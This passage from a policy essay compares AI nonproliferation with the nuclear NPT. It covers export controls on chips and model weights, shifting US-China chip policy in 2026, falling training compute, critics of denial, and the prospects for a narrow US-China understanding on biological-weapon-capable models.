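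Weights are much harder to control than hardware. A trained model is a computer file, and a copy works as well as the original. The US government's only export control aimed directly at weights was part of a January 2025 rule that it never enforced, and the November rule removed that control. Companies still have commercial reasons to guard their weights. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs is a discouraging precedent. Pakistan still needed years to build a plant from those designs, whereas someone with a copied model needs only enough chips to run it, usually far fewer than it took to train.

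Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can recall them. Open releases are easy to observe, but many companies would have to refrain from making them. Epoch AI's data include open models from OpenAI and Google as well as from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Alibaba, which has published many models, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service, so companies can change their policy without a government order. A ban by one country would probably achieve little if a foreign competitor published a similar model a few months later.

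Expertise is the hardest lever for a democracy to use, because researchers can change jobs, move abroad and publish their ideas. Still, the American controls of 2022 restricted the help Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China. Chinese laboratories already have the people to build models close to the frontier, so limits on expertise would matter more for countries without such laboratories. These limits also matter more for chip-making than for building models, because much chip-making knowledge is tacit. One lithography specialist warns that if ASML had to stop servicing machines in China, a Chinese competitor could hire ASML's local staff.

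### Reducing demand for AI

A state with advanced AI could offer something like a nuclear umbrella by promising to defend others against AI-enabled attacks, for example on their power grids. That might reduce a government's military reasons for developing its own AI, but its businesses and hospitals would still want to use the technology. So security assurances would probably matter less than they do for nuclear weapons, and access to the technology would matter more.

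An AI version of the NPT's bargain could offer countries cheap and reliable use of the best models if they agreed not to train their own above some level and accepted inspections. Holders could share models more safely than nuclear technology, because a customer can use a model over the internet without possessing its weights. A customer also learns less from using a model than engineers learn from running a reactor. But the holder can cut off a customer's access overnight.

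Washington limited the quantity of H200 chips China could buy and screened the buyers, but it did not ask China to restrain its own AI development, so the sales were not such a bargain. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", in other words keep Chinese companies dependent on American products. Sweden accepted a similar dependence in the 1960s when it chose reactors that needed American fuel, but Beijing seems to have seen the danger and held the chips back.

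The policy reversals also make a bargain harder to offer, because a threat works only if the target can avoid punishment by complying, as Miller argues of sanctions. China has faced chip controls since 2022 and has never heard what it could do to end them. A Chinese official would reasonably conclude that restraint would bring no lasting relief and that making chips at home is the safest course.

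Status is another possible lever. Sagan suggested Security Council seats for countries that stayed non-nuclear, and governments could give countries without frontier AI a real say in setting its rules. But AI still brings admiration, whereas the NPT led people to associate the bomb with outcasts. A president who boasts that his country is "leading by a lot" makes having AI look more prestigious.

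Domestic interests may be easier for outsiders to influence. Following Solingen's theory, outsiders would look for groups that lose from isolation. In China these include internet companies that wanted American chips. But domestic chip and tool makers gain from the restrictions, because they no longer face the best foreign competitors. Denial thus enlarges the group that wants self-sufficiency, much as sanctions on Iran strengthened organisations that profited from smuggling.

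Companies and ministries also influence the suppliers' policies. Nvidia lobbied for the H200 sales, and the Dutch government wants Congress to drop the MATCH Act. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Treasury accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against a company suspected of diverting chips. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Nuclear suppliers faced the same conflict between trade, diplomacy and control, but the sums at stake in AI are far larger. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in one quarter of 2026.

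### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Most states can give up nuclear weapons without becoming poorer, and many gain trade and aid by doing so, but giving up advanced AI could mean falling behind in nearly every industry. Hymans may be right that few leaders want the bomb, but leaders show no similar reluctance about AI. A regime that depends on most states complying willingly, as the NPT does, would have to provide AI's benefits in some other way.

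Progress in software also reduces the hardware needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, and that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, a fifth as many. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 146 on Epoch's capabilities index, compared with about 126 for GPT-4. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly, so the IAEA can use 25 kilograms as its amount of concern for decades, whereas a limit on computing power would need frequent tightening to keep the same capability out of reach.

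What denial can achieve therefore depends on its aim. If the United States wants to stay ahead of China, hardware controls may help for years, because each new generation of models has so far needed more or better chips. If it wants to stop anyone from getting a particular dangerous capability, such as expert help with designing a pathogen, hardware controls can only delay this. Kemp's argument about centrifuges applies to the second aim, since a state needs only a 1960s centrifuge to make material for a bomb.

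The delay may also be short. If a state has a 5 per cent chance each year of giving up for political reasons, the chance that it gives up during a four-month delay is less than 2 per cent, compared with about 23 per cent during a five-year delay. A few months are therefore unlikely to be long enough for a government to lose interest. They could still be valuable if companies used them to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws before attackers had a model that could find them.

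A nuclear test shows that a state has the bomb, whereas AI capability grows gradually and no single event marks its acquisition. Experts already disagree about whether open models are four or ten months behind closed ones. This uncertainty would make a treaty hard to enforce, because members could dispute whether anyone had broken it. It would also make threats less credible, because a government that threatens to punish a rival for crossing a line has to be able to say when that has happened.

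Finally, private companies develop and own the leading AI models, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and kept the designs secret from the start. An AI regime would have to bind competing companies that answer to investors, and many of these companies have never held a government contract. Reaching agreement might be easier in one respect, because a few large companies can agree on security rules faster than dozens of parliaments can ratify a treaty. But a company outside the agreement could profit from the others' restraint.

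### Nonproliferation for AI and its critics

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known case for applying nonproliferation to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track AI chips as they track fissile material, companies would protect their weights from theft, and developers would build safeguards into the models. They think rival great powers share an interest in this, as the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

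They expect deterrence, rather than denial, to manage the rivalry between those powers, because each state could sabotage another's attempt to dominate the world through AI. This resembles Debs and Monteiro's account of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes. Gradual progress makes such deterrence risky, since a state may misjudge how close its rival is to succeeding, as the United States misjudged Iraq in 2003.

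Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would fail or require very intrusive surveillance. They add that if AI were concentrated in a few companies, one company's failure could harm everyone. They prefer strengthening society's defences, for example by improving computer security and the screening of orders for dangerous biological materials.

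A related objection is that denying others advanced AI would entrench those who already have it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that restricting powerful models to a few companies and governments would give them dangerous power over everyone else. The NPT's history supports this worry, since its five recognised nuclear powers were still resisting specific disarmament commitments in 2026.

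The objection is probably stronger for AI, because the holders would gain an economic advantage as well as a military one, and could use it to stay ahead. The American rule already has some effects of this kind on friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless Washington has already approved them. China's complaint that the controls suppress its high-tech industries is self-interested, but China predicts much the same winners as Howard does.

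Denial is much easier to defend when it targets a narrow capability than when it targets general-purpose AI. Keeping a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen off the internet takes little away from other countries and protects them too. Reliable shared access to general-purpose AI would soften the objection to denial, but the holders would still decide who kept that access, so excluded states would want some control over the decision. The NPT's non-nuclear members accepted a permanent division into two classes partly because their neighbours also gave up the bomb. Countries without advanced AI would get less in return, because most of them worry more about depending on the United States or China than about their neighbours' models.

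### Could the United States and China collude?

At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on what Trump calls "super intelligence" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

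Coe and Vaynman's account of the NPT suggests that relations between the United States and China would have to change before the two could collude to deny AI to others. In the 1960s both superpowers already had the bomb, and they came to agree that their clients should not have it. Today China is the main target of American denial and is trying to escape the regime that the United States runs. Trump also ruled out sharing technology, saying he was "not looking to open it up".

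China and the United States would also both have to believe that the spread of AI hurts them more than it helps. China's open models win it customers and influence abroad, and give other countries an alternative to American products. The superpowers likewise saw advantages in some allies' nuclear weapons until those allies became harder to control. A serious attack by a terrorist group using an open model might change minds faster, particularly if it harmed both countries.

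The two governments could also agree about other countries' weapons and still not enforce the agreement together. At the September summit they declared that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, yet the same month China voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls. That gives Beijing a reason to keep the talks friendly, whatever they achieve on AI.

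Broad collusion to keep advanced AI from other states therefore looks unlikely in the next few years. A narrow understanding is more plausible. For example, the United States and China could each stop their companies from publishing models that give substantial help with biological weapons. This would not require the United States to drop its chip controls or China to stop releasing open models altogether. Such an understanding might also be hard to detect if, like the superpowers' nuclear understanding, it were reached partly in private. One sign would be Chinese and American developers withholding the weights of similar models at about the same time, especially if this lost them sales.
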